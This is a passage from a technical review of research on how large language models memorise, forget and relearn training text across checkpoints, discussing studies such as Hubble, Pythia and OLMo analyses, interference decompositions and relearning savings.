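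### How many copies exact recall needs

Training may raise a passage's log-probability by far too little for the model to recite it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training Pythia checkpoints in two versions, one with planted sequences and one without. The planted sequences were 100 extracts of 256 tokens from web pages published after Pythia's training data was collected, and a shuffled copy of each.

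Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after a single exposure. Even at the peak, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens in a row from the normal extracts and 5 from the shuffled ones. The conditions favoured recall, because the batch held 128 sequences instead of the 1,024 in Pythia's original training, and recall was weaker with larger batches. The sequence was also in the first batch after an optimiser reset, which tends to give the first few batches extra influence.

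Yet observational studies do find long passages that a model can recite and that seem to occur only once in its training data. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest 6% of the memorised sequences in their sample and found four explanations:

| Type | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The text follows a standard form, and the prompt usually supplies the details |
| Variation | 21% | Near-copies with different spacing, punctuation or wording escape the count |
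| Induction | 17% | The text continues a pattern, such as a numbered list |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns in a way that the prompt specifies |

In some of these cases, a checkpoint saved before the model had seen the sequence could already produce it. Someone testing only the final model would have counted these cases as one-shot memorisation.

With repeated exposure, later checkpoints learned to reproduce longer stretches than earlier ones, although Chang and colleagues found that later checkpoints gained no more from each exposure. Both findings can hold because exact recall depends on the final probability of each token, not on the gain. A better model starts with higher probabilities, so the same gain can make the correct token the most likely one at more positions. Likewise, the loss on shuffled extracts fell faster during training, but the models usually reproduced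 less of them because these extracts had started from a much lower probability.

### Hubble: controlled copies in full training runs

Most of these studies planted text while continuing to train a partly trained model. *Hubble* instead trained models of 1 or 8 billion weights from scratch, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination of model size and token count has a standard version and a version with planted text, including book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions.

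The team assigned each passage at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (some smaller sets used fewer levels). They removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted text, then placed each copy between two ordinary documents. The copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset in total. Passages with zero copies are the control group, and the standard models provide a second check.

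The table shows how well a loss-based attack could tell planted passages from zero-copy controls in the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The score is again the chance that the attack ranks a planted passage above a control; random guessing would score 0.5.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
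| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy of a planted passage is almost undetectable in either model. The smaller model needed 64 copies of a book passage to become as easy to attack as the larger model was with 16.

On nearly every task, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from a given number of copies when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion, an effect *Hubble* calls dilution. Bordt and colleagues similarly found that planted benchmark questions can lose their entire effect when there is enough other data. Part of the reason may be the longer gap between repeats. Sixteen copies are on average about 3,000 steps apart in the shorter run and 15,000 in the longer one, so interference has five times as long to act.

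Here too, the number of copies needed to see an effect depends on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough for a clear difference in loss, but exact recall of a 100-token continuation began to differ only at 16 copies.

### Early and late insertion

The *Hubble* team also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens to test the effect of timing. Two received all the planted text in either the first or the second half of training, and the other four received it in a single quarter. For passages with 256 copies, the team tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps. In all four single-quarter runs, log-likelihood on Wikipedia passages and the models' ability to pick the planted version from a pair of paraphrases both rose, peaked and decayed as already described.

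By the end of training, the model that received the text in the first quarter showed no memorisation on the team's tests. The model that received it in the last quarter memorised more than one that received the same copies throughout training, so the team suggests placing sensitive text early. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise state as a general rule that later data have more influence on a model's behaviour.

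Weight decay can explain only part of the difference. Under *Hubble*'s learning-rate schedule, a weight decay of 0.1 would leave about 53% of a component stored by the end of the first quarter of training intact at the end of training, compared with about 77% for the second quarter and 93% for the third. Interference was therefore probably also needed to erase all measurable memory of the first-quarter text.

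The timing runs do not isolate the effect of time, because the learning rate also fell during training, from about 0.00036 at the end of the first quarter to 0.0001 at the start of the last. Text from the first quarter was therefore followed by both more steps and larger ones. A run with a constant learning rate would separate the effect of time from that of step size. The tests also set only a lower limit on what a model retains, and seemingly forgotten text can sometimes be recovered.

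### What accounts for the different results

These experiments used different measures, but most of their disagreements shrink once we account for how many copies of a passage the model was trained on and how long ago it was trained on the last one.

| Study | Model size | Copies | Steps since the last copy | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 6.9B | 1 | 25–100 | About 12 tokens of exact recall |
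| Chang and colleagues | 7B | 10 | 1,500 | About 30% of the gain, from the fitted line |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 110M | 1–100 | Up to 10,000 | Exposure at the guessing level |
| *Hubble*, first quarter | 1B | Up to 256 | At least 36,000 | No measured memorisation |
| *Hubble*, last quarter | 1B | Up to 256 | At most 12,000 | More than with copies spread evenly |

More copies produce a stronger memory that takes longer to fade, but the studies do not support a universal number of copies needed for memorisation. The fitted law allows a rough comparison between the studies. For Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, $\tau$ was about 40 billion tokens at the middle checkpoint. *Hubble*'s first-quarter model trained on another 75 billion tokens after its last insertion, so the law correctly predicts that no memory should remain. The match is only suggestive because the two models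 differ in batch size and number of copies.

Larger models memorised more in every language-model comparison, while Jagielski and colleagues found little effect of size in image classifiers. They suggest that even their smallest classifier was large enough to memorise a lot. The advantage of larger language models may come more from faster learning than from slower forgetting. Chang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, but at the middle checkpoint the two lost their gains at almost the same relative rate (0.25 and 0.24 per tenfold increase in time).

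Lesci and colleagues proposed that large training steps both store new text strongly and disturb old text. If so, a memory should last longest when the learning rate is high during the exposure and low afterwards. Jagielski and colleagues saw this in their ImageNet runs when they cut the rate to a tenth at epoch 60. The classifier forgot pictures inserted just before the cut more slowly than those inserted just after it.

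### How planted text differs from natural text

Researchers choose planted text so that nothing else in the training data helps the model remember it. Natural text has quotations, near-copies and related documents, which can restore the model's memory of it after the last exact copy. Planted text should therefore fade faster than a natural passage with the same number of exact copies, especially if it consists of random characters. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that related text helps. Among the sequences that models memorised during fine-tuning, those with a low loss before fine-tuning overlapped most with the original training data.

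The subject of a passage seems to affect memorisation less. The *Hubble* team expected popular books to be easier to memorise than obscure ones, because people discuss them more on the web. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter models and only a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter models.

Other training updates can also work against frequent natural text more than against planted text. Eichin and colleagues found that in Pythia, these updates conflict with heavily duplicated sequences, which may be why the model needs so many copies to memorise them.

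The copies are also arranged artificially. Chang and colleagues repeated their passages every 100 steps, whereas copies of ordinary documents come at irregular intervals. The *Hubble* team kept each passage within a single training sequence, but an ordinary document may be split across two.

Even careful planting can let related text into the control group. In one *Hubble* benchmark, on sentences with missing words, many questions shared an opening sentence but were randomly assigned different numbers of copies. The standard models answered almost none of the questions correctly, but the models trained on planted text correctly answered more than half of the questions that had not been planted. The team concluded that the benchmark could not measure the effect of copy counts.

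## Memorised text across the checkpoints of released language models

Researchers know when a model trained on a planted passage, but they also choose the text and the schedule. They study which ordinary documents a model memorises, and when, using models released with their training data and many checkpoints. The main examples are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. All Pythia models trained on their data in the same order, so researchers can also compare model sizes on identical text.

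These studies cover far more text than studies that plant text, but they rarely have a control model that never trained on a given document. Most use the extractability test, with 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation. Predictable text can pass this test without being memorised, and several of the disagreements below come from confusing predictable text with memorised text.

### Predicting what the finished model will recite

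Before training a large model in full, a developer might want to know which sequences it will memorise. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* tests two predictors that take less compute, a smaller model trained on the same data and an early checkpoint of the large model. The target is the finished Pythia model with 12 billion weights. Precision is the share of sequences reproduced by the predictor that the target also reproduces. Recall is the share of sequences reproduced by the target that the predictor also reproduces.

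| Predictor | Share of the target's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1.4B model, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B model after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 2.8B model, finished | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B model after 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 6.9B model, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
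| 12B model after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B model after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Precision is high in every case, but recall is low unless the predictor uses a large share of the full run's compute. A developer can therefore trust a warning that the model will memorise a sequence, but can't assume that a sequence is safe because there was no warning. Anyone trying to stop private text from leaking needs high recall more than high precision.

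With 58% of the compute needed to train the large model fully, a finished smaller model predicts more of the memorised sequences than an unfinished large one (79.5% against 71.1%). Biderman and colleagues later summarised the same work as showing that intermediate checkpoints predict better than smaller finished models, but the figures support this only for checkpoints from roughly the last 30% of training. The comparison is also rough, because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences, which every checkpoint had already trained on, while the other figures cover the whole dataset.

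The checkpoint rows also show forgetting. A precision of 0.918 means that the finished model could no longer recite about 8% of what it could recite after 23 million sequences. A recall of 0.500 means that, at that earlier point, the model could not recite half of what the finished model recites from those first sequences, even though it had already trained on them. It may have learned to recite the rest because it saw later copies of the text or because its general predictions improved.

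The paper that introduced Pythia found that a sequence's position in the training data did not affect whether the model memorised it. In *Hubble*'s timing runs, by contrast, passages from the first quarter of training left no measurable memory. The two results may be compatible, because most text that Pythia can recite appears many times in its training data, so the position of any one copy should matter little. I would not take the Pythia result as evidence about text that appears once.

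### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the sequences that Pythia models can recite into three types:

- **Recitation:** the continuation occurs at least six times in the training data, like a software licence or a Bible quotation.
- **Reconstruction:** the text repeats a phrase or counts upwards, so a model could complete it without having seen it. An example is "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2".
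- **Recollection:** the model recites the text although it has at most five copies and no such pattern.

The threshold of six comes from comparing the losses of memorised and unmemorised sequences at each number of copies. The two groups' losses differed most at six copies and were almost the same for heavily duplicated text.

Recitation accounted for most memorised sequences in models of every size. Recollection's share grew from 4.49% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one, and it also grew fastest during the larger model's training. Reconstruction rose suddenly about 86% of the way through that training, perhaps because the model had learned more complex templates.

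The properties that predicted memorisation differed between types of memorised text. For text with up to five copies in the training data, each additional copy made memorisation more likely, and rare tokens made it less likely. Beyond five copies, the number of copies hardly mattered. An unusual prompt made memorisation more likely for both recited and recollected text, probably because only one continuation follows such a prompt, so the prompt identifies it.

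Much of the recollected text consists of legal and religious passages, which are presumably common. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model remembers small differences between versions. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, doubt that recollection is a separate mechanism. They trained image-recognition networks to identify the type of memorised text from the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. With non-memorised text added as a fourth class, the worst-recognised class had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 64.7%, where guessing would give 25%.

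A simpler division has three classes: non-memorised text; "guess" text, whose continuation is largely determined by the prompt; and "recall" text, which is everything else the model recites. This division raised the worst score to 89.0%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation after a few exposures may be an illusion. Huang and colleagues had already found that most sequences that seemed to be memorised after one exposure were templates, near-copies or similar cases.

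The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The classifiers used attention weights at the moment of recall, so they would miss differences in the model's other layers or in how a memory persisted through training. But the result is a good reason to doubt that every recollected sequence is a true memory of a rare text.

### Recited, lost and recited again

*The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024) tracked 1.2 million sequences, each from the start of a document, across 112 checkpoints of OLMo-7B saved 5,000 steps apart. At least one checkpoint could reproduce 44,559 of them, and the final checkpoint could reproduce 26,423. Only 1,127 could be reproduced by every checkpoint after the untrained one.

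Many sequences moved in and out of recall. The table follows the 24,687 that the model could recite 75% of the way through training.

| State at the previous checkpoint | Still recited at the next | Lost at the next | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already recited | 17,740 | 2,225 | 11% |
| Not recited | 2,409 | 2,313 | 49% |

The model had recited all but 129 of the 4,722 newly recited sequences at some earlier checkpoint, and it later recited all but 102 of the 4,538 that it lost. Rates were similar in a replication with Pythia-6.9B, where 14.9% of the recited sequences were new at the same stage and the model lost 14.3% at the next checkpoint.

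Image classifiers also repeatedly learn and forget examples, but each picture returns every epoch, whereas most documents in language-model training do not. Many of the text sequences that language models gain and lose probably sit close to the threshold for exact recall, where a small change at one token decides the result. Eichin and colleagues found direct evidence that the test is fragile. They retested sequences from a published list of what each Pythia model memorises, using the same weights, and could not confirm 10% to 20% of them. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computing set-ups. If such small differences can change so many results, thousands of training steps can too.

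Half of the sequences that the final OLMo checkpoint could recite had first become recitable in the initial 6% of training. Leybzon concludes that models memorise more of their data early on. However, Leybzon could not find OLMo's data order, so the experiment does not show whether the model had already trained on the documents containing those sequences. If the order was random, the model had trained on only about 6% of those documents by then. Most of the early recall therefore probably came from near-copies and templates. Leybzon's examples fit this explanation, since many of the longest-lasting sequences were standard text with a business's name, address and telephone number filled in.

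### Forgetting on text the model never trained on

Some of this rise and fall would happen without any memorisation. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained five 124-million-parameter models with different starting weights and data orders. At 222 checkpoints in each run, they measured the model's predictions for a million tokens of held-out text.

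They used surprisal, which is the loss in base-2 logarithms, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. To measure forgetting, they drew a smooth curve through each token's surprisal values and added up all its rises. This sum is the token's forgettability, and it is zero if the curve only falls. If the curve goes from 14 bits to 6, up to 9, down to 3 and up to 4, the forgettability is $3 + 1 = 4$ bits.

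The same tokens rose and fell at similar times in all five runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Each run had its own data order, so the particular documents in recent batches can't explain the similarity. The cause must be a change in the models' general predictions that happens in every run.

Around step 1,000, the models mostly predicted tokens by their overall frequency. Their predictions then came to resemble the statistics of two-token phrases, and later those of three-, four- and five-token phrases. A token that is common overall but unlikely after the words before it can therefore become harder to predict as the model improves. The probability of a token given the four before it explained 14.9% of the variation in forgettability, on top of the 8.3% explained by frequency alone. Longer contexts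 were associated with slightly more forgetting.

Of these tokens, 269 combined very high forgettability with very low final surprisal. In 92% of those, surprisal suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered, although the models never trained on the text. A cycle in recall therefore does not by itself show that a model lost a memory and regained it. To distinguish such cycles from memories lost and regained, Leybzon's comparison would need to include similar passages that OLMo had never seen.

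### Splitting a change in loss into three factors

Eichin and colleagues looked for the reason some memories need repetition and others do not. Their exact version of the interference formula gives the effect of one part of an update on the loss of a sequence $x$:

$$\Delta L_\rho(x) = -\,\|\Phi(x)\| \cdot \|u_\rho\| \cdot \cos\big(\Phi(x), u_\rho\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is one part of the update (a sequence in the batch, momentum or weight decay), $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$ averaged over the step, and $u_\rho$ is what that part subtracts from the weights. The factors are:

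- **Sensitivity**, $\|\Phi(x)\|$: how strongly the loss on $x$ reacts when the weights move.
- **Update size**, $\|u_\rho\|$: how far this part of the update moves them.
- **Alignment**, the cosine: positive if the move lowers the loss on $x$ and negative if it raises it.

The total change in loss is the sum over all parts. Take a network with two weights, no momentum, and $\Phi(x) = (3, 4)$, so that the sensitivity is 5:

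| Part of the update | $u_\rho$ | Size | Alignment | Change in loss on $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence itself | (0.02, 0) | 0.020 | 0.60 | −0.060 |
| Other sequences | (−0.03, 0.02) | 0.036 | −0.06 | +0.010 |
| Weight decay | (0.001, −0.002) | 0.002 | −0.45 | +0.005 |

The loss on $x$ falls by 0.045. If $x$ is missing from the next three batches and everything else stays the same, the loss rises by 0.015 with each batch, which cancels the gain. The amount of forgetting depends on how far the weights move as well as on alignment. Weight decay has a far more negative alignment than the other sequences but causes half as much forgetting, because it moves the weights so little.

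Eichin and colleagues studied six Pythia models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each model they sampled 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected ones, and two groups of 32 controls that the finished model could not recite. One control group had up to five copies and the other had more. At each checkpoint, they added these sequences to a batch of text from the end of the training data and computed a simulated update. The results for the one-billion-parameter model were:

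| | Recited | Recollected | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the sequence's own update | 0.3 to 0.4 | About 0.25 | About 0.18 |
| Alignment with updates from other data | Negative from step 256, and falling | Around zero | Around zero |

Weight decay updates also worked against recited text throughout training, but their alignment with recollected text approached zero in the second half. Eichin and colleagues argue from these figures that recited text needs many copies to repair the damage from other updates, while recollected text can last without many copies.

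In plain gradient descent with a very small step, a sequence's update points exactly along its own gradient, so its self-alignment would be 1 whether or not the model memorises it. The lower values here come from AdamW's rescaling and from changes in the gradient during the step. The difference between the groups therefore means that a sequence's update stays closer to the direction of its own gradient when the model goes on to memorise it.

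The cause of the conflict over recited text is also unclear. Near a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples, counting each copy, roughly cancel. The copies of a heavily duplicated sequence add up to a large gradient in one direction, so the gradient from the rest of the data must point the other way. Duplication would then cause the negative alignment rather than remedy it. The duplicated controls count against this explanation, because they also have more than five copies and show no conflict. But "more than five" could mean six copies or many thousands, so the two groups may differ greatly in how often their sequences are duplicated.

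The method also uses only 32 sequences per group. Eichin and colleagues did not have the optimiser's state, so they had to omit momentum and estimate AdamW's rescaling from 256 other sequences. With Pythia's settings, only a tenth of each real update comes from the current batch, and the rest comes from momentum. The contrast between recited and recollected text is plausible, but it needs to be tested on a model with a complete training record.

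### How early the differences appear

The loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on controls by step 256 of 143,000, and the loss on recollected sequences diverged by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for over 80% of the tokens in memorised continuations, almost twice the share for controls. Its score on BLiMP, a test of basic grammar, first levelled off at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues infer that much memorisation happens very early, alongside basic language learning. They place one transition around step 5,000, where the losses flatten, and another around step 20,000, where most of the influences settle. They based these boundaries on loss and gradient curves and did not compare them with the local learning coefficient.

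Much of the early lead for recollected text must come from these sequences being easier to predict in the first place, or from similar text having already appeared. The lead can't be mostly memory, because if copies come at random points, even a sequence with five copies has only about a one-in-twenty chance of having appeared by step 1,000, and still less than a one-in-two chance by step 10,000.

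Easy text can still help a developer who only wants to forecast memorisation. Eichin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict, from a single checkpoint, which of 128 sequences the finished model would reproduce. At step 10,000 the classifier was right 84.4% of the time using loss alone and 90.6% of the time with the alignment, sensitivity and update-size measures added, a gain of eight sequences. The added measures helped more in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%. In that model the controls also have a low loss and so look more like memorised text.

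These accuracies would not carry over to ordinary data, because memorised sequences made up half the sample. If 1% of sequences were memorised and the classifier were right 90.6% of the time on both memorised and unmemorised sequences, only about one in eleven of the sequences it flagged as memorised would be.

### Predicting memorisation before fine-tuning

Forecasts have worked better for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* describes a classifier that learns from the sequences a model did and did not memorise in one earlier fine-tuning run. It then predicts which sequences will be memorised in new runs, using measurements on the model before it is fine-tuned.

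These measurements include how well a sequence compresses, its loss, how much the loss varies between tokens, and the size of its gradient. They also include how much one small gradient step on the sequence lowers its loss, which is close to the self-influence that Eichin and colleagues calculate. A sequence counted as memorised if the fine-tuned model could continue it exactly for 50 tokens and the original model could not.

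The table gives results for Pythia 1.4B. The ranking score is again the chance that a random memorised sequence ranks above a random non-memorised one. The last column comes from a new run on a million different sequences.

| Fine-tuning data | Share memorised | Ranking score | Memorised sequences found in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.997 | 94.6% |
| Books | 0.053% | 0.999 | 97.9% |
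| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% | 0.983 | 73.5% |
| Code | 2.56% | 0.944 | 32.8% |
| Chat logs | 4.09% | 0.900 | 7.2% |

The figures for code and chat logs are low partly because, when a model memorises about 4% of the data, the top-ranked 1% can contain only about a quarter of the memorised sequences. For web pages, the classifier finds nearly all the memorised sequences but raises many false alarms. Even among the top 0.1%, only about 6% of the sequences are memorised. Checking or deleting 1% of a dataset is still practical. Removing the highest-ranked sequences before fine-tuning Qwen-2.5 1.5B substantially reduced memorisation, with almost no loss in performance.

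The classifier also worked on kinds of data, model families and model sizes that it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning is probably an easier case than training from scratch because the run is short, at most about 1,000 steps here, which leaves little time for interference. The original model is also fully trained, so measurements taken before the run should stay informative throughout it. A model trained from scratch changes drastically between its first checkpoint and its last.

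### Which weights recitation depends on

The loss formula is a sum over weights, so Eichin and colleagues could also add up the contributions of the weights in each layer. Sensitivity and self-alignment for memorised text were highest in the lower layers. Among layer types, self-alignment was highest in the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. The conflict between recited text and other data was concentrated in the lowest four layers.

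They then tested whether these weights matter in the finished model. They ranked weights by how much each had helped lower the loss on the memorised sequences, summed over checkpoints, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. They left out the input embeddings, the table of vectors for individual tokens, because zeroing those damaged the model's general predictions as much as its recall of those sequences.

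Zeroing 0.02% of the eligible weights, chosen using only scores from the first 2,000 steps, removed nearly all exact recall in the one-billion-parameter model. With scores from later checkpoints, zeroing 0.002% (at most about 20,000 weights) was enough, and this raised the loss on control text by less than 0.1. Zeroing one attention head in the first layer left only six of the 64 memorised sequences extractable, but raised the control loss by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

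These results are less decisive than they look because exact recall is easy to break. If an intervention leaves each of 32 tokens with a 90% chance of still ranking first, the model reproduces the whole continuation only about 3% of the time. Eichin and colleagues also tested the interventions on the same sequences they had used to choose the weights. The experiments show that reciting these sequences depends on a small set of weights, but the text itself could be stored more widely.

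In Dentan and colleagues' analysis, lower-layer attention mattered mainly for text the model could guess from the prompt, while recalled text relied more on short-range attention in the upper layers. This is another reason for caution, because some guessable sequences may have remained in Eichin and colleagues' sample even though they had filtered out repetitive text and code.

### Do larger models memorise faster?

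Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorise faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues agree that larger models forget less. In these models, other data and weight decay did less damage to recited text in the lower layers, and in the largest ones weight decay slightly helped memorised text. But Eichin and colleagues dispute that larger models memorise faster, because the loss on memorised sequences flattened around step 5,000 at every size they studied.

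Tirumala and colleagues measured how long each model took to learn a fixed share of the same text. But Eichin and colleagues drew a separate sample for each model from the sequences it ended up reproducing, so the smaller models' samples exclude any text those models never memorised.

That omission is large. The precision and recall figures for Pythia imply that the 12-billion-parameter model reproduces nearly five times as many sequences as the 70-million-parameter one, after the same number of steps on the same data. Larger models therefore memorise more of a fixed body of text in the same number of steps. It is an open question whether they also need fewer steps to memorise a given sequence. Researchers could answer it by following the sequences that both sizes eventually memorise.

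### Is the middle of training the safest place for sensitive text?

Leybzon tentatively advises developers to keep their most sensitive data away from the beginning and end of training. The advice is based on how many of the training examples memorised by the final OLMo model each checkpoint could already reproduce. This number grew by an average of 666 per checkpoint in the first fifth of training and an average of 87 per checkpoint after that, then jumped by 4,177 at the last checkpoint.

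The final jump appears because Leybzon chose sequences that the last checkpoint could reproduce. Choosing sequences that the model could reproduce at the 75% mark gave a similar spike there. The early growth is real and shows when the model became able to reproduce a text, but without the data order we can't tell when the model trained on that text.

At the end of the run, the model could still reproduce 94% of the sequences it had memorised by the first trained checkpoint. If these sequences are mostly templates, though, they lasted because similar text kept appearing in training, which would not happen with a secret that appears only once.

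The learning rate remains a possible cause of the pattern. Leybzon also took the Pythia replication as evidence against this, saying that Pythia's learning rate had no warm-up or decay, but it had both, as Lesci and colleagues describe.

Other evidence supports keeping sensitive text away from the end of training. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* reports that data from the final cooldown, when the learning rate falls towards zero, were much easier to extract than earlier data, even though the model had seen them fewer times. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* describes a test that identifies a model's origin by correlating the order of the training examples with the likelihood the model gives each one. The test still works after fine-tuning, so the order of the data has a lasting effect on the model.

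The evidence against placing text at the beginning of training is much weaker, and *Hubble*'s timing runs, which controlled when the text appeared, suggest the opposite. Early placement therefore looks safer than the middle for text without near-copies elsewhere in the data, although those runs covered only one model size. For a form letter or a contact page built on a common template, moving one document is unlikely to change much.

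*Emergent and Predictable Memorization* gives a different reason for putting sensitive text first, which is that developers can then test during training whether the model has memorised it. However, the first check, after 23 million sequences, would miss half of the early text that the 12-billion-parameter model could recite at the end of training.

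## Whether forgotten examples remain in the weights

A model may stop reciting a text for one of three reasons. Later training may have erased the information, leaving the model no better at predicting the text than if it had never seen it. The information may still be in the weights, but the prompt doesn't elicit it. Or the information may have moved to other weights, which matters to anyone trying to find or delete it.

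Two studies of fine-tuned facts show that a model can fail to give a fact when prompted even though it has stored it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts one after another from repeated statements. The model could no longer give some facts in answer to any test question, yet the statements of those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. About two thirds of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model answered 78% of rephrased questions correctly when they had the same plain layout as its training text, but only 30% when they were in its chat format.

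### Small random changes to the weights

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for texts that a model fails to reproduce at one checkpoint but reproduces at a later one, without being trained on them again in between. They used Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, and chose texts that appeared once, early in training, and were hard to compress. They prompted the model with 32 tokens and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its output into the true next 64 tokens, so a count of 0 meant exact recall.

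From step 10,000 to step 43,000 of Pythia's training, the distance for individual texts went up and down, but the average showed no trend. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that memories are stable. However, the model never memorised most of these texts, so the average would stay flat even if the model forgot the few it had memorised.

Duan and colleagues' main experiment is more informative. They selected texts whose distance was above 50 at step 10,000 and fell below 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They then made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added Gaussian noise of size 0.002 to every weight, and kept the best result for each text. These results were about as good as those of the step-19,000 model. Adding noise to the step-19,000 model made little difference. They conclude that training on other data acts like random noise on a memory, sometimes hiding and sometimes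 exposing it.

The best of 200 attempts will always look better than a single one, so the experiment needs controls:

- Noise did not bring out texts that the model had seen but never memorised.
- It did not bring out texts that came later in the training data either.
- Drawing 200 random continuations from the unaltered model, at each of four levels of randomness, did not reliably recover the hidden texts.

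These controls make luck an unlikely explanation, but the texts may have been easy. Duan and colleagues chose texts that the model was about to recite, but did not choose the controls that way. The hidden texts also had a much lower loss than the controls. One published example is an automatic message from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system, and another is a blog's disclaimer. Both probably have many near-copies, which a search for 30 matching tokens can miss. Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion weights could memorise an arbitrary sequence word for word after one exposure at Pythia's batch size.

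A better control would be passages that the model never trained on but can complete at a later checkpoint. If noise lets the model complete those too, the test is detecting text close to the threshold for recall. As it stands, the experiment shows that a model can be very close to reciting a text it currently gets wrong, but not that it learned the text from a single exposure.

### Faster relearning

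Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn a forgotten list faster than he had first learned it. Psychologists call the difference "savings". Researchers can run the same test on a network by retraining it on a forgotten example and counting the steps it needs to relearn the example.

A network's speed at relearning a forgotten example has to be compared with its speed at learning a new one, not with its speed the first time it learned that example, because networks also improve with practice. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models trained on one random string after another became faster at memorising new ones. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports that the effort needed to retrain an image network on an old task fell roughly as a power law with the number of times the network had trained on that task, but most new tasks also became easier to learn.

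Zhou (2026) controlled for this in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, using three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. One copy learned the fact, another saw both names but never together, and the third learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 other facts before training on the original fact.

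After 100 steps of the stream, the copies that had learned a fact were only slightly better at it than those that had not. During relearning, their log-odds for the right answer rose by 0.177 more on average than those of the other copies, which multiplies the odds by about 1.19. Having learned a wrong answer gave no such advantage (−0.002), so practice with the question alone does not explain the extra gain. A new fact took about four updates to learn, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18%.

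The copies that had learned the fact had only partly forgotten it, though, so they started relearning with a small lead. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for that lead. Attempts to make the model forget more damaged it so badly that the comparison became meaningless.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, tested for savings (faster relearning) after a much more complete loss. They trained speech recognisers on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French, to imitate children who lose their first language after an international adoption. Within 4,000 updates on French, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as with shuffled audio (25.4%). Yet when later retrained on German, these networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had trained only on French, and in 12.8% fewer than networks that had started with English.

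The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the lowest four of the twelve encoder layers with those of a French-only network. The original network had therefore probably kept general knowledge of German sounds rather than memories of particular recordings. It may also have forgotten less German than the test suggested. The researchers tested German by attaching the original German decoder to the changed encoder, whose output the decoder may no longer have been able to use.

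Savings in relearning show that earlier training left the weights in a state from which the network learns faster, but not that anyone could extract the example from the network without supplying it again.

### Documents that improve before they return

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found that a language model can partly recover forgotten text without being shown it again. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B on 100 news articles, going through them five times in the same order and taking ten gradient steps on each article every time. During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery.

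They measure it with a recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{peak loss} - \text{loss just before the article returns}}{\text{peak loss} - \text{loss just after the last training on it}}$$

If the loss on an article is 1.0 just after training on it, peaks at 2.0, and falls to 1.4 just before the model trains on it again, the score is 0.6.

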